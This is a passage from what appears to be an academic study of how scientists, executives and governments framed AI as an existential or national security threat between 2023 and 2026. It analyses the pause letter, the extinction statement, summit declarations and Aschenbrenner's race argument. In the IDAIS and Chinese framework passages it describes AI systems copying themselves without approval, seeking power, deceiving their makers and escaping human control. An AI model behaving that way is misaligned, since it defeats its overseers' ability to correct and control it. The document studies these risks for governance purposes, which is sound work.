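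As a way out, the signatories proposed that the companies and independent experts spend the six months writing shared safety rules. The institute's staff admitted that the wider reforms would take longer. When people worried that other countries would catch up, the staff replied that six months was too short for that. But the signatories had asked for a pause of "at least" six months, so if the rules were not ready by the autumn, the pause would have to continue, and this reply would become weaker each month.

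Companies could grant the letter's main request without any new law, and governments were only a fallback. The staff believed that the leading companies would like to stop but feared their competitors, and that a joint promise would relieve the pressure. Baruch and Gromyko had faced a similar problem with states, and it proved no easier to solve with companies. No leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training a successor to GPT-4 and would not for some time. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this, and he did not present it as agreement with the letter. The letter was a macrosecuritising move, with some doubt about the claim to survival, and its audience did not accept it.

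### Twenty-two words about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* appeared on 30 May. In its single sentence, the signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio signed again, and so did Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, who had just left Google to speak more freely.

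Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, deliberately left measures out of the statement. He told Roose that a list of thirty interventions "dilutes the message", and that he wanted to unite people who shared the worry but disagreed about what to do. This seems to have worked. Few people at the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter, but the heads of three of them signed the statement, which did not require them to stop anything.

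The sentence clearly meets the criteria on survival and humanity, and its signatories had ample standing. But it doesn't specify an audience, since a "global priority" could be one for governments, companies or the public, and it proposes no measure.

Several people proposed measures separately from the statement. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks called for guardrails, new institutions and as much international effort as countries had put into preventing nuclear war. A week earlier, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international agency for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such an agency would be an extraordinary measure if it could stop a country's projects. But the statement's several hundred signatories agreed only to its single sentence, and they may have disliked Altman's proposal, so signing is not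 evidence that they supported it.

### Threat, risk or neither

Mónica Ulloa Ruiz and Guillem Bas Graells studied 25 texts about AI for *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. They count the extinction statement as a macrosecuritisation based on threat because it presents AI as an existential threat to humanity, calls for urgent action, and groups AI with dangers such as nuclear war that have led to exceptional measures before.

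Their own criteria make this less certain. They describe a threat-based text as one that constructs a direct harm, offers a plan to defend against it and justifies exceptional measures. The statement names a harm but offers no plan. They also treat the language of risk as a sign of the other category, risk-based securitisation, which is close to Corry's riskification. The statement's 22 words include "risk" and "risks" but not "threat", and "mitigating" is also a term from risk management. But a risk-based text should propose lasting precautions, and the statement proposes none.

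Sears's definition makes it even more doubtful that the statement was a macrosecuritising move. The definition requires a speaker to offer hope of survival through extraordinary action, and the word "mitigating" implies hope but specifies no such action. This matters for Sears's theory because, if the statement was not a move, governments that ignored it did not produce a macrosecuritisation failure, and the case would no longer include the best-known warning about AI.

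The comparison with nuclear war does not imply particular measures, because governments have responded to the threat of nuclear war with test bans and inspections but also with thousands of missiles. An official could build a much larger national AI programme and plausibly claim to be treating AI like nuclear weapons.

Reading the extinction statement and the pause letter as parts of one campaign also strengthens the case for calling the statement a macrosecuritising move. Together, the two texts contain everything that the first four questions require. This reading is fair to Bengio, Russell and the many others who signed both, but unfair to Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who signed the statement without ever asking for a pause.

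### Executives who warn about their own product

The most famous signatories also aroused the most suspicion. Roose remarked on the unusual position of executives who were racing to build a technology while arguing that it posed grave risks. Critics could see several ways for these executives to gain from the warning. It could advertise their products by implying that the technology was powerful. Altman supported licences for the largest models, which OpenAI could afford more easily than a small rival. Legislators focused on extinction would also have less time for bias, surveillance or the market power of a few firms.

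Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk. They report that some critics regard the idea of uncontrollable AI as a political manoeuvre by people who want to speed up technology or redesign human beings. Bareis and his colleagues themselves see "strategic opportunism" in how well-known Silicon Valley figures make alarming claims, which bring attention, political power and venture capital.

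Defenders of the statement reply that only some of the signatories were executives. About twenty of the first fifty names on the Center's page belong to people at companies that develop AI, and slightly more belong to academics. The academics include Russell, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the climate scientist Alan Robock, who were not selling AI models. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a committee of the Canadian parliament that the charge of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false" because the concerns predate OpenAI and Anthropic by decades. The warnings from Wiener to Bostrom support his point. Krueger thought the executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but were mostly frightened of what they were about to build and wanted somebody to defuse the race.

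Academics are not always independent. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing had been president of Baidu, Hinton had worked for Google for a decade, and university laboratories often depend on companies for money and computers. Commercial interests also differed. Meta, whose leaders did not sign the statement, released its models for others to use and modify, so it had reason to fear strict licensing. Musk signed the pause letter in the same month that he registered a new AI company.

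The presence of so many academics is good evidence that companies did not invent the warning, but it explains little about why the executives joined in. Having an interest in a claim does not make it false, and interested speakers are normal in securitisation theory, since ministers who declare emergencies usually gain power by doing so. The executives were unusual because they were also the source of the threat. They kept developing the technology they warned about, though they could have taken the most obvious measure themselves by stopping.

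For this reason, their absence from the pause letter is more revealing than their signatures on the statement. They endorsed a statement that required nothing of them but did not sign a letter that asked them to pause for six months. They could fairly answer that a company that paused alone would only give its lead to a less careful rival. But the letter asked all of them to pause together, and publicly supporting it would have meant giving up little unless the others agreed.

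### The scientists' dialogues

Some of the same scientists named a danger and proposed measures against it in a single text. In October 2023 Bengio, Russell, Zhang and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, brought Chinese and Western researchers together at Ditchley Park near Oxford for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces their statement. They wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. If a system crossed an agreed red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets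 on safety.

At their next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants set out the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it might do any of these things. A country would have to pass an international audit of its rules to keep its access to global markets.

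In Venice in September 2024, IDAIS participants turned to relations between governments. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks states to cooperate on safety even while they compete over what AI can do. It contains plans for emergencies and for research on how states could verify each other's claims. This was an attempt to get around the rivalry that Sears blames for most failures of macrosecuritisation, but safety is difficult to separate from competition when the most effective safety measure is to stop building something. Futurism found the statement full of measures but rather vague about the risks, whereas the extinction statement had named a risk without proposing any measures.

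Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statements from these three meetings as risk-based macrosecuritisation, because the participants wanted to bring AI into ordinary government business without extraordinary measures. This classification fits the statements' tone, but not all of their content. They also write that governments or an international agency would probably have to securitise AI before they could register, monitor and control all systems above a certain capability. The scientists at Ditchley had asked for most of these measures. Excluding a country from world markets would also be hard to present as routine regulation.

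On the six questions, the Dialogues therefore produced clearer macrosecuritising moves than either the extinction statement or the pause letter. In Beijing the scientists also presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Enthusiasm at a meeting does not commit officials to anything, though, and this account comes from one of the organisers.

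### From the Security Council to Bletchley Park

Politicians found the extinction statement easy to quote. In June 2023 Guterres said that scientists were "declaring AI an existential threat to humanity". *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), quotes the remark. On 18 July the UN Security Council, chaired by Britain, held its first meeting on AI. Guterres supported a new UN body to deal with it. Yi Zeng, a Chinese scientist who had signed both of that year's warnings, spoke to the council about the risk of extinction. The council passed no resolution, and the Russian delegate doubted that it should be discussing AI at all.

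In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning almost word for word in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues note. In the same speech she proposed an expert panel like the one on climate change and offered European start-ups time on public supercomputers to train their models. In October Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, read out the sentence. He immediately added that people need not lose sleep over it, and said that his government would not rush to regulate.

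Sunak invited governments to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the European Union had reached an agreement there. The United States and China took part but Russia did not, so two of the three states that Sears counted as great powers were present.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, begins with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI. In the fourth paragraph, the governments acknowledge that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether people misuse or lose control of them. They do not mention extinction. They recommend proportionate, "pro-innovation" regulation and encourage developers to be open about how they test for dangerous abilities. Each country is to write its own "risk-based policies",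 and together they will "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks.

The governments that agreed to the declaration were the audience the scientists needed, so it is better read as their answer to the scientists than as a macrosecuritising move. It is weak as such a move and was hardly meant as one. The governments accepted that the danger might be grave and chose to manage it with research and precautions, which is riskification in Corry's sense.

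| Question | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Bletchley Declaration | Dialogues, 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat to survival? | Hesitantly, in the form of questions | Yes | No, catastrophic harm | Yes, as a possibility |
| 2. Humanity as referent object? | Yes | Yes | Broadly, people everywhere | Yes |
| 3. Extraordinary measures and a way out? | Yes, a pause or moratorium | No measure | No | Yes, though some scholars disagree |
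| 4. Standing, and an audience able to grant the measures? | Yes, companies and then governments | Standing, but no named audience | The speakers are the audience | Yes |
| 5. Acceptance? | No | Leaders quoted it | Agreement among governments on a milder claim | Friendly words from officials |
| 6. Reordered policies and sufficient action? | No | No | Ordinary policies | No |

The pause letter also had some influence on these events. In April 2023 a group of European legislators working on the EU's AI law distanced themselves from its more alarming passages, but agreed that AI needed political attention and called for a world summit. UNESCO used the letter to press governments to apply its own existing ethical principles faster. Both responded to the letter's concern about AI without taking up its call for a pause.

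### A change of subject

After the Bletchley summit, ministers told the UK Parliament that Britain had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. They also said that Bengio would lead an international report on the science. Two days before the summit, an American executive order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests.

The emphasis soon began to shift. The *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, issued at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, put innovation and inclusion next to safety in its title. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments at the same summit. In November, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which did not include China. In the network's mission statement, the members describe themselves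 as technical organisations.

When governments met in Paris in February 2025, the event had become the AI Action Summit. In the trust and safety paragraph of its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, the signatories praise the earlier summits and "note" the companies' voluntary commitments. The risks they promise to keep working on are those to the integrity of information. China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The next summit, in India in 2026, had "Impact" in its name. Loss of control still came up there, for instance when speakers in a session on the EU's code of practice referred to Bengio's research (Digital Watch, *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance*, 2026).

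Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security, including the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Its staff continued to study whether people could lose control of AI, but the government now justified the institute mainly on grounds of national security. In Sears's terms, this was a small shift from protecting humanity towards protecting the nation. It was not a securitisation, because the institute gained no emergency powers.

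### Acceptance or politicisation?

Von der Leyen and Sunak gave the extinction statement what Roe calls moral support, but no parliament or international body granted a mandate for extraordinary measures. On the fifth question, then, the statement was accepted only in words. This support was easy to give because the statement contained no request that a politician could refuse.

Governments politicised the danger even by the strict standard in *When is securitization morally required*, which calls for concrete measures. They met it by setting up testing institutes with budgets and staff, since declarations alone would not have been enough. The summits turned to other topics after 2024, but several of the institutes survived.

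Whether the outcome was a disappointment depends on what the signatories wanted. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers hoped to bring the risk into the Overton window, the range of ideas considered acceptable in public debate. Vuori would recognise this as an attempt to put an issue on the agenda, and in those terms the statement succeeded within months, though the people who had asked for a pause got much less.

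The effects were slower in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats Chinese scientists' attendance at Bletchley and their signing of the extinction statement as part of the history of China's counterpart to the safety institutes. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke publicly about losing control of AI, apparently for the first time. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* doubts that he meant what safety researchers mean by it, because party theorists seem to use "human control" more broadly, to include preserving human judgement. Even if he meant the same thing, he said it more than a year after the Paris summit, when the American government had lost interest in the earlier summits' agenda.

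The International Dialogues also continued. In Shanghai in July 2025, scientists again called for red lines on the sidelines of a conference where Hinton met Chinese officials in private, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. They changed their approach in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports their warning that, within a year, people with little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before. They called this a "common threat" to states, with risks to critical infrastructure and national security, and mentioned loss of control among the longer-term challenges. Lewis-Jones would probably approve, since a government can act on such a warning for purely national reasons. But governments do not have such reasons to act on every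 danger in the Ditchley statement, and one that fears hackers may well decide that it needs more powerful AI to stop them.

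## How governments write about AI

Rishi Sunak's decision to read out the extinction statement is evidence only that one leader was willing to repeat it. To learn how governments usually write about AI, scholars have to apply the same method to many official documents and count what they find. Two recent studies have tried this, one on American texts and one comparing the European Union, the United States and China.

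### Enemies in one office, rules in another

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 texts from American government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". Most came from securitisation theory, and they added the others after a first reading. They then counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

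"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" (1,135), "control" (659), "militarization" (575) and "regulation" (457). "Threat" had 383 uses and "adversary" 255. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" 7 times. "Adversary" occurred with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. This pattern fits Corry's distinction, since writers tend to propose rules when they describe risks and discuss the military when they describe enemies.

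The totals don't show how widely the documents differ. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president. The commission's report reads very differently from the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023.

| Share of all codings in the document | Commission | Executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarisation | 10.67% | 1.60% |
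| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count 696 mentions of China in the commission's report, and "adversary" makes up 5.5 per cent of its codings. In the executive order, "risk" alone makes up 42.24 per cent. They explain the difference by each body's mandate. A security commission's job is to look for enemies, whereas the White House was instructing departments that mostly write and enforce rules. A 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs legislators, also fits the pattern, with militarisation making up 43.7 per cent of its codings. A 2024 State Department text on AI and development contains no enemy, no threat and nothing in need of protection, so they classify it as ordinary politics.

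The party in power may also explain the difference. Most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the evidence on this inconclusive, but some of it favours their own explanation. The commission and the research service both advised Congress, so their language is poor evidence of Trump's views. Trump also signed an order in 2020 on trustworthy AI in federal agencies, in language closer to that of risk. On the other hand, ChatGPT came out between the commission's report and Biden's order, so their authors were writing about different technology as well as for different offices. A better test would follow one office through several presidencies, but 25 texts from government, science and the press are too few for that.

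The study also covers only documents from government websites that discuss AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so it can't show how much official writing about AI concerns security. A farm department's paper on crop sensors, for example, would not have qualified. The coding involves judgement too. "Control" can mean export controls or a person's control over a machine, and the study does not report whether a second reader would have labelled the passages the same way.

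### Scientists and the species

Most of the scientific texts, including the extinction statement and the International Dialogues, took humanity as the referent object. They often called the risks "catastrophic", a degree of urgency that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did not find in the domestic government documents. Even an article arguing that AI is not an existential threat described humanity as facing smaller dangers from it. An exception was a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted to protect the "free world" from China.

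This finding applies to scientists who issue warnings and may not apply to scientists in general. The Center for AI Safety and the Dialogues exist to draw attention to dangers that affect everyone, so their statements naturally mention humanity. A random sample of computer science papers would probably mention it much less.

A government that writes about protecting the nation rather than humanity will not necessarily make humanity less safe. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears AI could help someone make biological weapons. If it requires developers to limit what their models can do in biology, people abroad benefit as well. A government might also order companies to guard their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so that China cannot copy them. This would keep the weights away from terrorists too. But if a government's main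 fear is that a rival will get transformative AI first, it may militarise the technology or, in the extreme case, attack the rival's data centres. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effects depend less on whom a government wants to protect than on which threat it names and how it responds.

### One vocabulary, three kinds of regulation

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used a program to link words that appeared together within any 15-word stretch of official texts from 2023 to 2025. The texts included the European Union's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

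They scored each pair by comparing how often the words appeared together with how often they would do so by chance. If P(x) is the share of windows containing the word x, and P(x,y) the share containing both x and y, the score is

log₂ [P(x,y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ [−log₂ P(x,y)]

The score is 1 if the two words only ever appear together and 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts. For example, if "safety" and "health" each appear in a tenth of the windows, chance would put them together in one window in a hundred. If they actually appear together in one window in twenty, the score is about 0.54, which is close to the figure for these two words in the European texts.

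Guo and Zhang also measured how central each word is in the network. A word's degree centrality is the share of the other words that it is linked to. Its eigenvector centrality is high when it is linked to well-connected words, and Guo and Zhang treat this measure as a sign of where the practical work of governing takes place.

| Measure | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
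| Highest degree centrality | "High risk" (0.367) | "Risk" (0.388) | *Anquan*, meaning safety or security (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | "Conformity assessment" (0.455) | "Education" (0.437) | "Generated content" (0.484) |
| Word most closely tied to "safety" | "Health" (0.517) | "Robustness" (0.383) | "Stability" (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. European officials treat AI as a product that needs a certificate before it goes on sale. The Americans treat it as a system that has to work reliably in a school or a bank. The Chinese treat it as part of the country's infrastructure, whose output must not disturb social order. Governments can therefore sign the same declaration on AI safety, as they did at Bletchley Park, and then regulate different things. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability"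 and think it would hinder cooperation even among governments that sincerely wanted it.

The evidence is much stronger for Europe than for the United States. "Health" occurs 83 times in the European texts. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each fall into exactly 15 windows, the number that a single occurrence produces as the program moves past it. Each word therefore probably occurs only once, close to "safety", so the account of American safety as an engineering matter may rest on a single phrase. In the Chinese texts, "stability" falls into 135 windows, which implies about nine occurrences.

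Guo and Zhang do not say how many documents they studied, and the only American one they name is Biden's order. The most frequent American term in their data is "automated system", which appears often in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published by the Biden White House in 2022. If that document or others based on it make up much of the sample, the results describe how one administration wrote about AI and civil rights, and largely leave out the Pentagon.

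They also acknowledge that officials may not enforce policies as written, so the differences in practice are partly inferred from differences in vocabulary. They go too far in claiming that the three powers cannot be competing over a single asset because they govern different objects. Two governments can regulate chatbots in entirely different ways and still compete for the same chips.

The study assumes that all three governments have securitised AI. But certificates, industry-specific rules and labels on AI-generated content are permanent regulations, which Corry would call riskification at most. The results are better evidence of how governments brought AI into ordinary politics than of securitisation.

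### Security as a call to work in China

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so counting its uses cannot distinguish concern about product reliability from concern about state security. Research on China has relied more on interpretation than on counting. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter in order to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The leadership in Beijing already has the powers it needs and wants effort from these groups.

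Zeng thinks this language succeeds in China because the country has long worried about technological backwardness and the Communist Party worries about keeping power. But Zeng warns that the language could turn policy inwards and harm the industry it is supposed to help.

*China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) describes how local officials put economic growth ahead of Beijing's security aims when they carried out the 2017 national AI plan. The plan stressed the urgency of national security and competitiveness, but it also told local governments to build AI industries and industrial parks, which officials took as permission to compete with each other. China had set a target of making 70 per cent of its own semiconductors by 2025, but by 2024 the estimated share was about 30 per cent. The central government has taken more direct charge since 2022, after American export controls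 made the shortage worse. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly criticised local governments for reckless investment.

Bartley calls this a deepening securitisation, but other scholars give security a smaller role. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe a cycle in which policy moves between control and growth as leaders reassess the economy and China's technological position. Zeng's own view in a later book, as Forsyth summarises it in *Book Review*, is that economic priorities drive Chinese AI policy more than security does. The two views are compatible if security language is used partly to get people to carry out economic policy.

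They also disagree about timing. Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority. Unpacking China’s Tech Policy through Sage-King Governance*, date the "comprehensive securitization" of Chinese technology policy from 2012, ten years before the shift that Bartley describes. Liu and Tan include all of science and technology, while Bartley looks at who controls AI investment, so they use the same word for rather different changes.

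A rival's success in AI has often alarmed governments. According to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), ChatGPT made Chinese officials fear that their country was falling behind and that the chatbot would spread unwelcome ideas. They regulated generative AI and promoted it at the same time. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a model good enough to alarm the United States.

Chinese military writers had reacted in a similar way for years. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers 140 Chinese articles, published between 1988 and 2022, that present the United States as a rival, a standard of comparison and a model to copy. The first article already contains a call for "some sense of urgency" about an American decision-support system. A few writers, such as Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned against adopting AI too quickly, but they feared confusion in the army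 rather than danger to humanity. The sample consists of articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles, which probably favours enthusiasts. None of the articles states the official position.

### Humanity's shared future

Chinese leaders often speak of humanity. Xi's best-known foreign policy slogan is the "community of a shared future for humankind", which the party introduced in 2012 and Xi set out at the United Nations in 2017. Vuori finds that the slogan mainly desecuritises, although it sounds like the beginning of a macrosecuritising move. Xi uses it to reassure the other great powers about China's rise and to argue against a "Cold War mentality". Some topics under the slogan are exceptions. For example, Xi has called terrorism "the common enemy of mankind".

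AI was not among the exceptions. Vuori found that Chinese texts present cyberattacks as a problem for states, not as a threat to humanity. Vuori's hypothetical example of such a threat, described as science fiction, was an AI-based virus that copied itself, evolved and made worldwide communication impossible. In September 2024, the year Vuori's book came out, a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that listed the possibility of AI copying itself, seeking power and trying to take control from people. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks, and asked for early warning and emergency response systems. His remarks in July 2026 about losing control of AI continued this trend.

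Since Vuori's research, Chinese officials have added AI itself to the list of dangers, but the remedies they propose are still standards, monitoring and international cooperation. This is riskification, so Vuori's reading of the slogan still largely holds. Vuori also observes that other governments have not adopted the security language China has proposed for the world, so a clear Chinese warning about AI might not persuade them either.

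### Words and powers

Counting words can help with the first three of the six questions, because the answers are usually in the text, but it can't show whether anyone accepted the claim. The 2017 plan would score highly for security language, but its readers built industrial parks. In 2021, the American commission recommended using "choke points" to slow Chinese progress. The laws and export controls that followed are much better evidence of acceptance than a count of 696 mentions of China.

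Governments can also use unusual powers while writing in mild language. Biden's order has few military terms, but its requirement that companies report on their largest models relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. By Floyd's standard, applying such a law to a new problem is arguably an exceptional measure. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the order as risk-based securitisation, but note that aviation and drug companies face similar reporting rules in normal times. Assessing the order therefore requires considering its legal basis and how routine its reporting rules are, as well as its wording.

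A larger sample would make the counts more reliable, but it would not solve this problem. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, another study based on securitisation theory, uses 44 documents, which is still few given how constantly governments publish on AI. Researchers who extend a count past January 2025 also have to account for a sudden change in official vocabulary when Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, even though the technology and most of the civil servants stayed the same.

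### AI or the rival as the threat

American official texts since then have mostly described the danger as losing to China. The Trump administration called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. Wu (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as National Power*, reads the National Security Strategy of November 2025 as treating AI as a source of state power, and argues that the omission of AI risk governance is deliberate. Such an omission would be hard to detect by counting codes. American texts do still address dangers from AI itself, however. The July plan also calls for research on controlling AI systems and for testing whether models could help someone build weapons.

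Congress has used similar language. In the title of a report, the House of Representatives' committee on China accuses the country of buying what AI it can and stealing what it must. Xiao (2026) discusses the report in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. In *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks' website, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, makes the comparison quoted in the title. In the same article, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead. These statements are national securitising moves or close to them.

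Chinese official texts are less direct than American ones about naming the other country as a rival. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews 62 academic publications and a selection of policy documents. It finds that American officials openly describe China as the main challenge, while Beijing rejects talk of a new cold war as a smear and accuses Washington of trying to contain China. This accusation still presents the United States as a danger. Qi (2026) writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* that both countries regard AI as a key factor in the future military balance, and that Xi has repeatedly called for faster progress in military AI.

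Up to mid-2026, Chinese leaders were readier than American leaders to list loss of control among the dangers of AI, and less ready to name the other country as a danger. This comparison depends on a few prominent texts, some of which reach foreign readers through scholars at Chinese universities. Neither Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells nor Guo and Zhang can confirm it, because their corpora end in 2024 and 2025 respectively.

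Hostile language has not prevented the Chinese and U.S. governments from talking. Their heads of state met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University.

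## The case for winning the race, 2024 to 2025

The best-known argument for winning the AI race came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people might control machines much cleverer than themselves. According to Lawfare, he released his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024, while raising millions of dollars for an investment fund to back its thesis. He took the danger of losing control of AI as seriously as many of the scientists who had issued warnings in 2023, but concluded that the United States and its allies should build superintelligence before China could.

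### How a lead could buy safety

Aschenbrenner expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any intellectual work at least as well as humans, by about 2027. He expected superintelligence, far beyond human ability, to follow before the end of the decade because AGI systems could do AI research. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than ten years.

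Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's, though the Iraqi army was at least as large. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in superintelligence might even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and tiny drones could disable missiles before launch.

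He thought China could still compete despite export controls. Over the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. China could also steal algorithms or finished models from American companies, whose security he considered very poor. He thought a dictator with superintelligence might then rule forever, since robot soldiers and police would never join a revolt.

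The safety argument for winning the race is that a large lead gives developers time to slow down. Aschenbrenner expected that they would need to do so at some point, perhaps for six months, to make sure they could control their systems. A two-year lead would allow this, but with a two-month lead they would probably keep racing for fear that China would overtake them.

Aschenbrenner calls an international safety treaty "fanciful" because a country could gain so much by cheating. In the 1980s the superpowers could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building some more would have changed little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a single secret programme could win the race. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology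 in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

Baruch's plan of 1946 also asked a rival to accept limits while the United States kept its advantage, and the Soviet Union refused. Aschenbrenner argues that China would have no alternative by the time the offer came. But he expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike while the race is still on, so the period before the offer could be the most dangerous.

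In another chapter, *The Project*, he predicts that the American government will take charge by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, the core researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to provide trillions of dollars. He compares this to the Covid pandemic, when officials played down the danger until March 2020 and Congress approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", but he also recommends a government project, arguing that it is the only sane option and should start early.

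### What the essay sets out to protect

An early critic who applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's essay counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three described a race with China and only one clearly referred to the danger AGI poses to humankind. Aschenbrenner puts humanity second when he writes of a duty to serve "the free world—and all of humanity". In Buzan and Wæver's terms, defending the free world is an inclusive universalism rather than a claim about the survival of the species.

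These counts measure only what Aschenbrenner emphasised. In *Parting Thoughts*, he reduces his position, which he calls "AGI realism", to three principles: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up", which covers both war and loss of control. A better test of his priorities is what he would choose if national and human survival conflicted, and *The Project* contains almost exactly that case. Officials get ambiguous results from tests of whether they can control their next system, and consider delaying it for three months. Then they learn that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner asks what they should do, but says only that such decisions need a proper chain of command.

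More broadly, the critic argues that the essay helps create the race it describes. Aschenbrenner dismisses calls for an indefinite pause as "clearly not the way" without examining how one might work. He then says the United States can't pause because it must lead. If officials believe him, they will start a project, China will see it and respond, and the response will seem to confirm that a race was under way all along.

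The critic also argued that AGI might cost so much that only a government in fear for its survival would pay for it, in which case a campaign to frighten the government would bring the danger closer. This argument has weakened since, because private investors have been willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

The critic's best argument is about how the United States would use its lead. Aschenbrenner wants officials to believe that the nation's survival depends on supremacy, and later to give up part of that supremacy for safety. The history of the atomic bomb suggests that this is difficult, because the Manhattan Project continued even after it was clear that Germany had no bomb.

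### A second Manhattan Project

Five months after the essay came out, a similar proposal reached Congress. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on China, is separate from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Its members wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. All 12 members voted for the report as a whole.

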